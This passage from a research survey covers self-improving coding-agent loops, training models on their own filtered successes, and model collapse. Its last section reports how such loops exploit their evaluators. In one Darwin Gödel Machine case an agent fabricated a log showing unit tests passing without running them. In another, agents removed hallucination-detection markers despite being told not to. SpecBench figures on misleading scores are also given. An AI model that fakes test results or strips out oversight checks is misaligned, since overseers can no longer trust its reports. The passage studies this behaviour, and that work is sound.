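If the DGM's changes are generally useful, they should still help when a different model runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues compared the first agent with the best evolved one on 200 SWE-bench tasks and on the full Polyglot benchmark.

| Benchmark | New model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
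| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench gains are large, and they were even larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search. The first agent scored slightly lower with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the crude editing tool may have been limiting the newer model.

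Zhang and colleagues also interpret the Polyglot results as evidence of transfer, but gains of just over one point are weak support. The agents ran on o3-mini during the Polyglot search, so the DGM may mostly have fixed problems specific to that model. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unimproved agent raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than 80 rounds of self-editing had achieved. Polyglot tasks also mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so better tools for finding and editing code probably matter less there.

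A better test of whether the improvements transfer is to run an agent on a benchmark that its search never used. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the first agent. A Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) that practised only on Python exercises produced an agent that also did well in other languages. The improvements therefore extend beyond the practice tasks, but how far depends on which benchmark the search used.

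The SWE-bench tests cover a narrow range of software. All 200 tasks come from three Python projects, and about three-quarters come from one, the web framework Django. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) reuses the DGM's set of 50 Django and Sphinx tasks but bases its main comparison on 60 tasks from 11 projects in a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### What the DGM could not change

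The DGM's agents could rewrite their own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the archive, the rule for admitting agents to it or the formula for choosing which agent to modify next. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed to save computing. Comparing two selection rules would require a separate search under each, and a single search on SWE-bench already took two weeks. These rules are also code, so a coding agent could in principle edit them, and some later systems let agents edit parts of the improvement procedure.

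## Choosing which earlier agent to build on

SICA and the DGM both favour parents with high scores, on the assumption that a better coding agent will also make better changes to itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score in completed searches with the best score among its descendants. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, so an agent's score is a weak guide to how well its descendants will do.

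In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took four groups of four evolved agents and had every agent produce three children by the same procedure. In every group, another agent's children improved on their parent more than the highest-scoring agent's children did. On banking-assistant tasks, existing selection rules picked the parent whose children improved most 18% and 9% of the time, less often than random choice would have (25%). On command-line coding tasks, they picked it 60% and 56% of the time. Measuring improvement over the parent puts strong agents at a disadvantage, though, because an agent that already solves most tasks leaves its children less room to improve. Starting from a strong agent may still be a good way to get the best final agent.

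### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues named the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) after Julian Huxley, the biologist whose idea of clades it uses. They would ideally rank agents by clade-metaproductivity (CMP), the expected performance of the best agent in a clade when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the final clade of a ]

Here U is an agent's true success rate. An agent can score badly and still have a high CMP if its changes make later agents better at improving.

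A theorem connects CMP to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It shows that a machine that knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent matters.
- Tests are repeatable, so earlier tests don't affect later ones.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

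The proof also limits each decision to accepting or rejecting one child. In this setting, CMP is the expected final result of building on a given agent, so picking the agent with the higher CMP is optimal by definition. The theorem doesn't show that the HGM is optimal, because it has to estimate CMP from a limited number of tests.

Its estimate is the pass rate of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

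Suppose agent X passes 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 30. Pooling these results gives X an estimate of 14/40, or 0.35. Agent Y passes 4 of 10, but its descendants pass 18 of 30, so its estimate is 22/40, or 0.55. A rule based on the agents' own scores would rank X higher, while the HGM ranks Y higher.

This estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the best agent in the clade. The HGM reduces the difference by testing promising agents more often. If one agent in a clade passes 35 of 50 tests and another passes 1 of 5, the estimate is 36/55, or 0.65, which is close to the better agent's score of 0.70. Weighting the two agents' scores equally would give 0.45. For an agent with no descendants, the estimate is just its own score, so the HGM has no more information about a new agent than the DGM does.

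### Separating new agents from new tests

The HGM doesn't always build on the agent with the highest estimate, since an estimate based on few tests may be wrong. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance good options against uncertain ones. For each agent, it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures))

where the passes and failures are those of the whole clade. It then modifies the agent with the highest draw. The draws cluster around the clade's pass rate, and more tightly when there are more tests. With τ at 1, Y's draw beats X's about 96% of the time. If a clade has taken no tests, every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the agent often gets a turn. The HGM sets τ to the total budget divided by what remains of it. Halfway through, τ is 2 and Y beats X more than 99% of the time.

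Unlike the DGM, which tests each new agent immediately, the HGM treats creating and testing as separate steps. After N tests, it creates a new agent if it has no more than N^0.6 agents, and otherwise tests one existing agent on one task. The rule allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800, so the average number of tests per agent rises from about 6 to about 15.

Thompson sampling also picks which agent to test, this time using only each agent's own results. An agent that fails its first nine tasks will rarely be given a tenth. Because creating and testing agents are separate steps, many processors can work at once without waiting for each other.

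### How much the choice of parent matters

Wang, Piękos and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and a budget of 800 tests.

| | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with best descendant, weighted by number of tests | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Same correlation, unweighted | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Final score | 56.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% |
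| CPU-hours for 800 tests | 517 | 1,231 | Did not finish |

The HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead on Polyglot, 30.5% to 27.1%, is also about two tasks. SICA's SWE-bench run stopped producing new agents after 360 tests because its prompts had grown too long for the model.

The HGM used less than half as much computing as the DGM, but this is weak evidence that it chooses better parents. At least part of the reduction comes from running steps in parallel, which keeps the processors busy.

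The correlations are better evidence for the clade estimate. The researchers left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant, so that the prediction didn't include the result it was meant to predict. If Y's best descendant belonged to a branch that passed 10 of 12 tests, the prediction for Y would use only the remaining 18 tests, of which 8 were passed. The estimate still predicted better than the agents' own scores, although its advantage on SWE-bench is small without the weighting. Each figure also comes from a different search. The DGM and SICA figures differ even though both use an agent's own score as the predictor, so some of HGM's advantage may come from the particular agents its search produced.

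A longer run suggests that the HGM's improvements are partly general. Over 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% for the starting agent to 61.4% for the final one. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model.

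In November 2026, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reported a new comparison of the HGM and the DGM on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. From a starting score of 60.0%, the HGM reached an average of 88.3% over three runs and the DGM 86.7%, a difference of one task. With a second model and one run each, the DGM solved one more task than the HGM. The HGM was again much faster, taking about 16 hours to the DGM's 43, and cost about $30 compared with $45. With the first model, both systems' agents did at best slightly better than the starting agent on two other benchmarks.

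The same work introduced ELITE, which never scores its candidates on tasks. It writes seven separate changes to one parent, compares the code and combines the changes that fit together. ELITE reached 85.6% on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and its agents improved by 9.3 and 5.3 points on the two other benchmarks. Another version tested the seven candidates and kept the best one. It reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but scored lower than ELITE on the other two benchmarks. This result comes from a single run.

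Random selection can work fairly well too. In one experiment in *Hyperagents* (2026), a version of the DGM that can edit its own improvement procedure started at 0.030 on a combination of reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It reached 0.428 when parents were chosen at random, 0.491 when it could rewrite the selection rule, and 0.532 with a human-designed rule based on scores and numbers of children. Random selection was enough for most of the improvement. A good rule may add something, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

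### Sharing experience between lineages

Each change in the DGM starts from one of the parent's own failures, so a new agent doesn't benefit if an agent in another branch has already solved the problem.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes GEA, a system in which agents learn from each other. GEA picks two parents at a time. Each parent contributes its past code changes, a failed attempt at a task, the log of that attempt and the test result. Both parents read all of this, and each then edits its own code.

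GEA chooses parents by score and novelty. It represents each agent as a list of ones and zeros for the tasks it solved and failed, and measures the distance between two agents as

d(i, j) = 1 − (zᵢ · zⱼ) / (‖zᵢ‖ ‖zⱼ‖)

If two agents each solve five tasks and have four in common, the distance is 0.2. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its four nearest neighbours, much as in Lehman and Stanley's novelty search. GEA then ranks agents by

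score × √novelty

An agent with a score of 0.6 and novelty of 0.04 gets a ranking value of 0.12, while one with a score of 0.4 and novelty of 0.16 gets 0.16. The lower-scoring agent ranks higher because it solves more unusual tasks.

GEA reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while a DGM-style system without sharing reached 56.7% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues ran the DGM-style system for twice as many rounds so that both systems produced the same number of agents, with the same models and at similar cost. The two systems also chose parents differently, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of sharing.

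Some evidence suggests that useful changes did spread. GEA's best agent had eight of nine important tool improvements, while the other system's best agent had five. The four missing from that agent had all appeared elsewhere in the system's archive. In another test, the researchers put bugs into an agent's code. GEA repaired them in 1.4 rounds on average, compared with 5 without sharing, but it had paired each faulty agent with a working one.

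The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) chooses parents the same way as the HGM but can base its edits on more kinds of evidence. It can edit an agent after a single failure, compare the agent's attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. It favours tasks that some agent has already failed, which makes it more likely that two lineages will have attempted the same task.

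Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparing failures should help. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. Editing one of the five at random has a one in five chance of hitting the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. In simulations where comparisons did not improve the odds of a successful repair, the MGM did no better than the HGM.

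With 200 tests and 24 new agents each, the HGM improved an agent from 68.3% to 73.3% on SWE-bench, and the MGM improved it to 78.3%. On Polyglot, the HGM raised the agent's score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the MGM raised it to 93.2%. The MGM reached 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons across lineages, so either kind of comparison alone did about as well as the HGM, and only the combination did much better. The two kinds of comparison could reinforce each other, but Liu and colleagues ran few repeats, so the full system could also have had an unusually good run.

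### Recording which changes failed

*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) keeps a short record of every change it tests. A model describes each change in general terms, such as adding retries for badly formatted output, and the system stores the description with the child's score minus the parent's. Before an agent modifies itself, the system shows it up to five changes that helped other agents and up to five that did the most harm. Every ten rounds, a separate model that isn't given the task also suggests kinds of change that the search has neglected.

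MetaShare builds on the *Hyperagents* system and matched or exceeded its final scores in five areas. It found its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer rounds, but used more tokens in two of the three areas where Bhutani and colleagues compared token use. They reran *Hyperagents* in only two of the five areas and used its published results for the other three.

The controls test the failure records more directly. On a task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, an agent that saw only successful changes reached a median of 69% on the validation set over five runs. Adding the failures raised the median to 73%, also over five runs. On Polyglot, the full system scored 45%. When the researchers replaced the failure records with shuffled ones of the same length, the score fell to 38%, so the benefit did not come just from a longer prompt. Without any records, the system scored 28%,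 even though it still generated three proposals per round.

The Polyglot figures overstate the records' contribution because the full system also learned to switch the agent to a different model. With the original model, it scored 34%. The paper-review result is smaller but easier to interpret.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), a method that draws on the records of every agent the search has tested. PCE decides which agents can become parents separately from which can serve as evidence, so an agent barred from the archive can still inform later changes.

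PCE first picks a parent and a task. A model then compares how all the tested agents handled that task and writes a short summary with the number of successes and failures, one observation about what separates them, and up to three files to inspect. For one Django bug, 6 of 17 agents solved it, 10 submitted nothing and one changed only a test. Earlier versions had allowed more retries, which had not reliably helped. The new agent instead checked whether it had produced a repair before finishing, and tried again if it had not.

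Yan and colleagues compared PCE with GEA using the same models, starting agents and selection rule. PCE scored 72.1% on 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% on all 225 Polyglot tasks, compared with 68.9% and 90.8% for GEA. It used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, mainly because its agents finished tasks in fewer steps. On SWE-bench, the agents in each system's population collectively solved about the same share of tasks, 85% for PCE and 84% for GEA, but PCE's best agent came closer to its population's total.

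More text alone did not produce the gain. The table shows the best scores on the 60 Polyglot tasks used in the search.

| Evidence available when changing an agent | Best score |
|---|---|
| Records of the two parents (GEA) | 90.0% |
| Summary of the parents' records | 91.7% |
| A separate summary for every agent | 93.3% |
| One comparison across all agents (PCE) | 100% |

Each row shows one run, but PCE's other two runs reached 98.3% and 100%, well above GEA's 85.0% and 81.7%. The perfect score was partly luck, since the winning agent averaged 96.0% when the researchers tested it five more times, compared with 92.0% for GEA's.

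In each of PCE's three Polyglot runs, the largest gain also came from a parent that scored below the median at the time. These gains were 17, 19 and 18 tasks, while GEA's largest were 6, 6 and 8. Both systems chose parents by the same rule, so good evidence about what to change probably mattered more here than the choice of parent.

### Failed agents as parents and as evidence

A loop that deletes a failed agent loses both a possible parent and the evidence of what went wrong. The MetaShare experiment on paper review tests the value of that evidence most directly, and it found a modest benefit from keeping it. GEA and the MGM also learn from failed attempts, but their experiments don't separate the value of failures from the value of successes. In PCE's main runs, every child passed the initial screening, so its results mostly concern agents that the search had not chosen as parents.

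Failures seem to be most useful when an agent can see what caused them or compare them with successes. Yan and colleagues gave a model different kinds of evidence and repeatedly asked it how to improve the same agent. For one task, the model proposed only changes to the agent's instructions when it saw transcripts of other agents' failures. When it saw a summary comparing all the agents, two of its five proposals added a check to the program itself.

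A system that keeps the evidence but discards agents can still lose its best one. *Beneath the Surface* replayed admission decisions for 16 sets of candidates. The systems' own rules kept the best candidate in 15 sets. A stricter rule, which required a higher average score and allowed only small losses on individual tasks, kept it in six. The stricter rule also kept fewer candidates overall, so a designer has to weigh a smaller archive against a higher chance of losing the best agent.

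Records of failure can mislead as well. An unlucky test may make a useful change look harmful, and later agents in every lineage may then avoid it. Bhutani and colleagues also warn that MetaShare will record a change as something to avoid if it makes an agent more cautious but lowers its score. They suggest exempting some kinds of change from the failure records or judging them by a separate measure.

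## Training a model on its own successful attempts

The loops described so far change what surrounds a frozen model. A loop can also update the model's weights by training it on its own successful attempts. The model makes several attempts at each of many problems, a checker removes the failed attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that passed. The updated model then makes the next round of attempts.

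### From STaR to current agents

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop to teach a model to reason before answering. Given ten worked examples, the model wrote reasoning and an answer for every training question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and had the new model answer the questions again. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

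*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes ReST-EM, which samples many answers per question in each round, whereas STaR took one. For each competition mathematics problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and trained on at most 10 correct ones. After three rounds it solved 41.9% of the held-out problems. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than collecting more data at the start.

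Developers now apply the same filter to whole agent transcripts and call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *EvoCUA* (2026) trains a computer-use agent on its own successful runs. The number of attempts at each task depends on how often the agent currently succeeds at it, and a judging model marks redundant steps so that the agent doesn't learn them. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places the filter between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage makes four attempts at each question, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model then trains on about a million examples that passed the filter.

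*CodeScout* (2026) notes that many coding agents learn from a stronger model's successes instead of their own. For *Marathoner* (2026), the model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three scaffolds, and 40,820 of its runs passed every unit test. Such training shows that filtering for successful runs works at scale, but part of the gain comes from the stronger model.

In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), filtering a model's self-generated training data prevented a large drop in performance but produced only a small gain over the original model. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 across five benchmarks before this training, 0.421 after training on its filtered runs, and 0.205 after training on unfiltered runs. On SWE-bench, the version trained on filtered runs scored 0.618 and the version trained on unfiltered runs scored 0.090.

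### What a perfect update would do

Singh and colleagues derive the update that this kind of training approximates. Let x be a problem, y a complete answer, and r(x, y) equal 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The new probability of an answer is

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · r(x, y) / Σ_z p_old(z | x) · r(x, z)

The sum covers all possible answers z, so it equals the model's old success rate on the problem.

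Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 6% of attempts, by drawing a diagram in 2%, and fails in the other 92%. After a perfect update on the successful attempts, it uses algebra 75% of the time and a diagram 25% of the time, the same three-to-one ratio as before. A second round changes nothing, because no wrong answers remain. A perfect update therefore never loses a correct method or a problem that the model could sometimes solve, but it can't add new ones, because an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

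If real training narrows the range of correct answers, the cause must be a difference between real training and this formula. One difference is that the model learns from a finite sample. Among eight correct attempts at the problem above, there is a 10% chance that none uses a diagram. Over repeated rounds, the share of correct attempts that use a diagram rises and falls randomly, and if it reaches zero, later rounds have no examples to restore it. An archive of programs can lose variety in a similar way.

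The sampling settings also affect how varied the training data is. ReST-EM sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours more probable words, so its training data was already narrower than the model's full range of answers. STaR took only the most probable word at each step.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out how the training step changes the probability of each word. Rewarding a correct answer makes the words in it more likely and all the alternatives less likely, including those that would have led to other correct answers. The formula treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on some problems can change how it handles others and can even weaken safeguards that no task tests.

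### How hard problems drop out

A model can learn from its successes on a problem only if it has some. The table shows what happens with eight attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.016 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 33.7% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 4 |

A model that attempts each problem eight times will produce about 400 correct solutions to 100 problems it solves half the time, but only about eight to 100 problems it solves 1% of the time. Nearly all of the easier problems will appear in the training data, while more than 90 of the harder ones will be missing. ReST-EM keeps at most 10 solutions per problem, which reduces this kind of imbalance when the model makes more attempts but doesn't add solutions to problems it never solved. To have a 90% chance of solving a problem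 at least once when its success rate is 1%, the model needs 230 attempts.

A problem with no successful attempts to train on can become harder for the model to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes this loss to small samples, since exact reweighting would raise the success rate on any problem the model has some chance of solving. Eight failures give the model almost no information about how to solve a problem, while training on easier problems keeps changing the shared weights. The rare correct solution can therefore disappear before the model ever samples it. Zhou's remedy is to keep the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight early attempts all failed. This improved the success rate both with one attempt and with many.

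The imbalance between easy and hard problems grows with each round. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) studied repeated self-training with four models and found that examples the model rarely solved made up less and less of its training data. Restoring them improved results. According to *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models* (2024), solutions to the harder problems can end up almost entirely missing.

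STaR stalled for this reason once it solved no new problems. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the model the correct answer as a hint for each question it had missed, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the reasoning without the hint. This often raised accuracy, but when Singh and colleagues tried it, many more solutions reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) avoids hints by making the problems slightly harder each round, so that the model can already solve some of the new ones. This works when someone can order the problems by difficulty, as with adding increasingly long numbers.

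### One try against many

Does such training let a model solve more problems, or only make it more reliable on those it could already solve? Researchers compare success in one try, called pass@1, with success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has only become more reliable will improve at pass@1 but not at large k.

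Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which also samples attempts and checks them but usually makes failures less likely as well as making successes more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) began the debate by reporting that RLVR-trained models solved more problems than their original models when given one try, but fewer when given tens or hundreds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern within a single training run. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average success rate on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries.

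Training can raise a model's success rate in one try (pass@1) while reducing the share of problems it solves in several tries. Suppose one method solves 80 of 100 problems, another solves only the remaining 20, and the model picks each method half the time. It succeeds in 50% of single tries and solves 99.9% of the problems within ten. If training makes it pick the first method 95% of the time, pass@1 rises to 77%, but the share solved within ten tries falls to about 88%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version: if each method is the only one that works on some problems, any shift that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one problem. The loss disappears if the model can learn each problem independently, or if one method is at least as good as the others on every problem. The theorem describes a model that only reweights fixed methods, so it doesn't rule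 out learning a new one.

How often this loss occurs is less clear than the early graphs suggested. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, retested nine public models with statistics that account for the same attempts being reused at every k. Only one model showed both an early lead and a later deficit, and that result was narrow and did not survive correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison. With an 8,000-token limit, one original model was cut off in 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version.

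Yang then gave four models up to 32,000 tokens on 1,060 new competition problems. With one try per problem, two models with 1.5 billion parameters scored 8 and 11 percentage points higher than their original model, but with 128 tries they scored 2 points lower. The evidence did not show a loss for the other two models, which had 7 billion parameters. Each of the smaller models failed all 128 tries on 33 problems that the original had solved at least once, and solved about a dozen that the original had not. On those 33 problems, more than half of the attempts gave the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave one model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to nine of these problems, it finished correctly only 17% of the time.

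The case for real expansion rests on several kinds of evidence:

- ReST-EM, the closest of these methods to pure filtering, beat the original model at every number of tries that Singh and colleagues tested.
- Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although a larger number went the other way.
- *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a model with a trillion parameters. Its success in 1,024 tries rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success in one try kept climbing.
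- *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that many tries reward lucky guesses. When it counted only answers with correct reasoning, RLVR helped at every number of tries.

Agents that use tools may also have more to gain. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that need two searches, where the second depends on what the first finds. With 64 attempts at each question, the original agent solved 77 of 100. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, including five the original had missed, but missed one the original had solved. An agent trained to imitate expert transcripts for the same practice questions solved 73. The gain over the original agent could be chance, but the difference between the two trained agents is harder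 to attribute to chance, since nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement learning agent and one only by the imitation agent.

In Yang's own experiment, training on reference solutions worked better than reinforcement learning. Four models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the original model at around 200 tries. At 4,096 tries, they solved 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems than the original, although the evidence for a loss was firm for only one of the four. A model trained on reference solutions stayed ahead of the original throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 tries. Those solutions came from outside the model, so the result doesn't show that training a model on its own successes would work as well.

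These experiments indicate that most of the gain from training is in reliability. The trained model can solve some new problems and can no longer solve some others, but both numbers are small compared with the improvement in its success rate on a single attempt. This trade-off is usually good for an agent that gets one attempt at a task, but worse for a loop that relies on many varied attempts to find something new.

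### Model collapse and what prevents it

When each model learns from the previous model's output, quality can decline, a process called model collapse. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the early findings. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that the rare parts of the original data disappear first, and Alemohammad and colleagues found in 2023 that quality or variety falls unless each generation gets enough fresh real data. The cause is similar to what made the diagram method disappear. A finite sample misses some rare items, so the next model learns that they are even rarer, and its mistakes also enter the data.

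Filtering changes this because the checker adds information that the model lacks. An answer key or test suite removes errors before the next model trains on them, so accuracy can rise even though the model wrote all the solutions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) notes that filtering often works in practice but that theory has only begun to explain repeated rounds of it. But a filter can't recover a rare correct solution that the model didn't sample, and a poor filter lets errors through.

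Retained original data can supply the missing examples. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps repeated training stable. Another approach is to add each generation's output to all the earlier data instead of replacing it. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an analysis in which accumulating data stops errors from growing without limit in a simple statistical model, but also cites an argument that it only delays collapse.

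STaR and ReST-EM use no human-written solutions in their later training data, but they keep the original problems and answers and restart from the original model each round. Restarting limits the damage to other abilities. Singh and colleagues found that restarting and continuing from the latest model gave similar results on the coding problems used in training, but restarting did much better on a different coding test. Restarting did not prevent overfitting, since a second round on those 2,342 coding problems made held-out performance worse while training performance kept rising.

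### Discarding failures or learning from them

A loop that trains only on successes ignores most of what a weak model produces. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a common form of RLVR that scores each attempt against the others at the same problem. Training only on successes raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 56.1%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%. The model trained only on successes improved faster at first, but its answers quickly became less varied and the GRPO-trained model overtook it.

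Zhu and colleagues tested training on successes and failures separately. Training only on successes improved results on a single try, but the trained model did worse than the original when given more than eight tries. Training only on failures gave a similar single-try result and matched or beat the original at up to 256 tries. When training lowers the probability of a wrong answer, the freed probability goes to the alternatives roughly in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them. This is closer to the ideal update than raising one sampled success at the expense of everything else, but it depends on the model already having good alternatives.

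However, Xiong and colleagues, who measured average accuracy per attempt, found that training on problems where every attempt failed could do serious harm, and that much of GRPO's advantage over a simpler method came from skipping them. Chen and colleagues instead measured performance at 256 tries, and found that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised it above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Their own method, which concentrates on such problems, kept the original model's 78.5% at 256 tries on one olympiad benchmark, but scored 37.1% in one try, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

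Failed attempts also contain good work. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a model trained on 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers improved greatly, and trailed one trained on correct solutions by only 5% to 10%. The wrong solutions came from a strong reasoning model, whereas GLM-4.6 got much worse when trained on its own unfiltered runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) found in a manual check of 20 transcripts that at most 24% of the steps in agents' failed runs were mistakes. It therefore uses a judging model to mark the bad steps and trains the agent on the rest. *FailForge* (2026) builds training data from coding tasks that a success filter always leaves out because every attempt failed.

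## How loops come to exploit their own tests

A loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highly, including changes that raise the score without improving the work. When a model exploits a test in a single attempt, the false result affects only that attempt, but a loop saves the exploit and builds on it in later attempts.

### Why saving a trick makes it worse

Suppose 2% of an agent's attempts contain a trick that the evaluator misses. If the agent attempts each of 100 tasks once, about two of the results will be false, and the rest will be unaffected.

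Suppose that a loop produces one new version of the agent per round, that 2% of new versions contain such a trick, and that a keep-if-better rule saves only the highest scorer. The chance that a trick has appeared by round n is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% after 10 rounds, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. If the trick scores higher than any genuine version, the loop saves it and every later version descends from it. Real progress may also stop, because if the best genuine agent scores 0.4 and the trick scores 0.8, the rule will reject a genuine improvement to 0.6.

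An archive slows this takeover because agents that don't use the exploit can still become parents. For example, an archive might hold ten agents without children, nine that score 0.4 and one that scores 0.8 by a trick. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents, the exploiting agent has a 28% chance of selection, compared with 10% if the choice were random. If it has a child that inherits both the trick and the score, the chance of selecting one of the two in the next round is 37%.

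### Two cases from the Darwin Gödel Machine

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, describes two cases of this kind. In one, an agent was supposed to run unit tests on its code with a command-line tool. It never ran them, but wrote a log that looked like the tool's output and showed every test passing. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

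Sakana AI counts this as reward exploitation, although a false log would not pass the benchmark's own tests. The more direct harm was to the agent's later decisions. That harm can spread to the next generation, because Zhang and colleagues' system bases each change on the logs of the parent's attempts.

The researchers then asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix the problem. They added markers to the agent's tool use, wrote a scoring function that used the markers to detect invented output, and had the system optimise that score. Many of the resulting agents contained real solutions. Others, including the perfect-scoring agent mentioned earlier, removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, so the function detected no invented output.

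The evaluator was vulnerable because it relied on part of the code that the agent could edit, much as the bug-fixing agent could rewrite its own tests. The researchers caught the exploit by reading the record of code changes, which is practical for a few dozen agents but much harder when a search produces thousands.

### How often the score misleads

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem by giving an agent one set of tests to work with and holding back another. It also reprints an earlier version of the study, in which agents spent 100 steps improving a piece of code.

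The earlier version used two kinds of task. In 43 of them, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The agent saw how fast the kernel ran by itself, while the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained using it. In the other 10, the agent had to improve algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. It saw its results on a few test cases, while the hidden score covered the full set.

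Zhao and colleagues counted an optimisation as exploitation if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. By this measure, 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm optimisations were exploitation. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps to 57.8 after 100. They think that most of the real gains come early, and that later steps increasingly select changes that help only on the visible test.

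This definition is broad enough to count a kernel as exploitation if it runs faster but makes no difference to training as a whole, even if the agent used no trick. The figures therefore show how often a rising score was misleading, which is more often than agents cheated.

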